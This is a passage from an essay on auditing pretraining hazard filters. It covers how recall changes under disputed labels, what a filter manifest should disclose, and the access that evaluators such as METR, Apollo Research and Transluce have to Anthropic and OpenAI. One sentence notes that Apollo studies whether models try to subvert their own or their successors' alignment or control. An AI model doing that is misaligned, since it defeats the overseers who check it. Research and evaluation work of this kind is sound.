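Disagreement about borderline subjects can change a recall figure a great deal, even when everyone counts correctly. Suppose a developer treats certain vaccine papers as harmless, and an auditor finds that 3,000 of them remain in the invented corpus. If the auditor counts those as hazardous, the minimum recall falls from 90% to 69%.

A manifest can show what the developer's figure means, though it can't settle that disagreement. O'Brien and colleagues took their definition from WMDP-Bio, which covers six topics, including dual-use virology and bioterrorism. Because the definition is public, a critic can point to a missing topic. If the developer also keeps the labelled test documents, an auditor can relabel them under a different definition and recalculate recall.

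Wei and colleagues found a similar weakness in the EU's rules for social media platforms, which require "indicators of the accuracy" of automated moderation without defining accuracy. Platforms could therefore choose the measure that makes them look most accurate. For the test set, the manifest should give the number of hazardous documents the filter removed, the number it kept, and the same two counts for harmless documents. Any of the usual measures can be calculated from these four numbers.

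### Who could see a confidential manifest now?

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. It lists "training information" among the things too commercially sensitive to publish, and says it gives evaluators deep access to such information instead. This access could include the training corpus and its filters, but Anthropic does not specifically promise to show them.

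In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the plan as covering "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Hazard filtering is part of a training pipeline, so METR would have good grounds to ask for a manifest if Anthropic keeps one. METR might need help from biologists to judge the labels. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR.

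The new terms are much better than those for a review that METR published five days later but had agreed to earlier. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. An auditor who received a manifest on the earlier terms, without the files, could check whether its numbers were consistent but not whether they were true.

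Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, partly because some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also argues that Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority. This is a serious objection to relying on METR's judgement about redactions or disputed labels. It matters less for digests and counts, because another auditor with the same files could repeat the checks and get the same result.

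OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It named four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, to examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The assessments that Apollo Research and Transluce describe would not cover a pretraining filter:

- **Apollo Research** has six people at OpenAI for four months. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the four areas of work all concern whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or control, and whether anyone could detect it.
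- **Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests for models after post-training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge. But Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, and the same right would be valuable in an audit of a hazard filter. If an auditor could report that a developer had withheld the training run's file list, readers would know that nobody had checked whether the model was trained on the filtered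 data.
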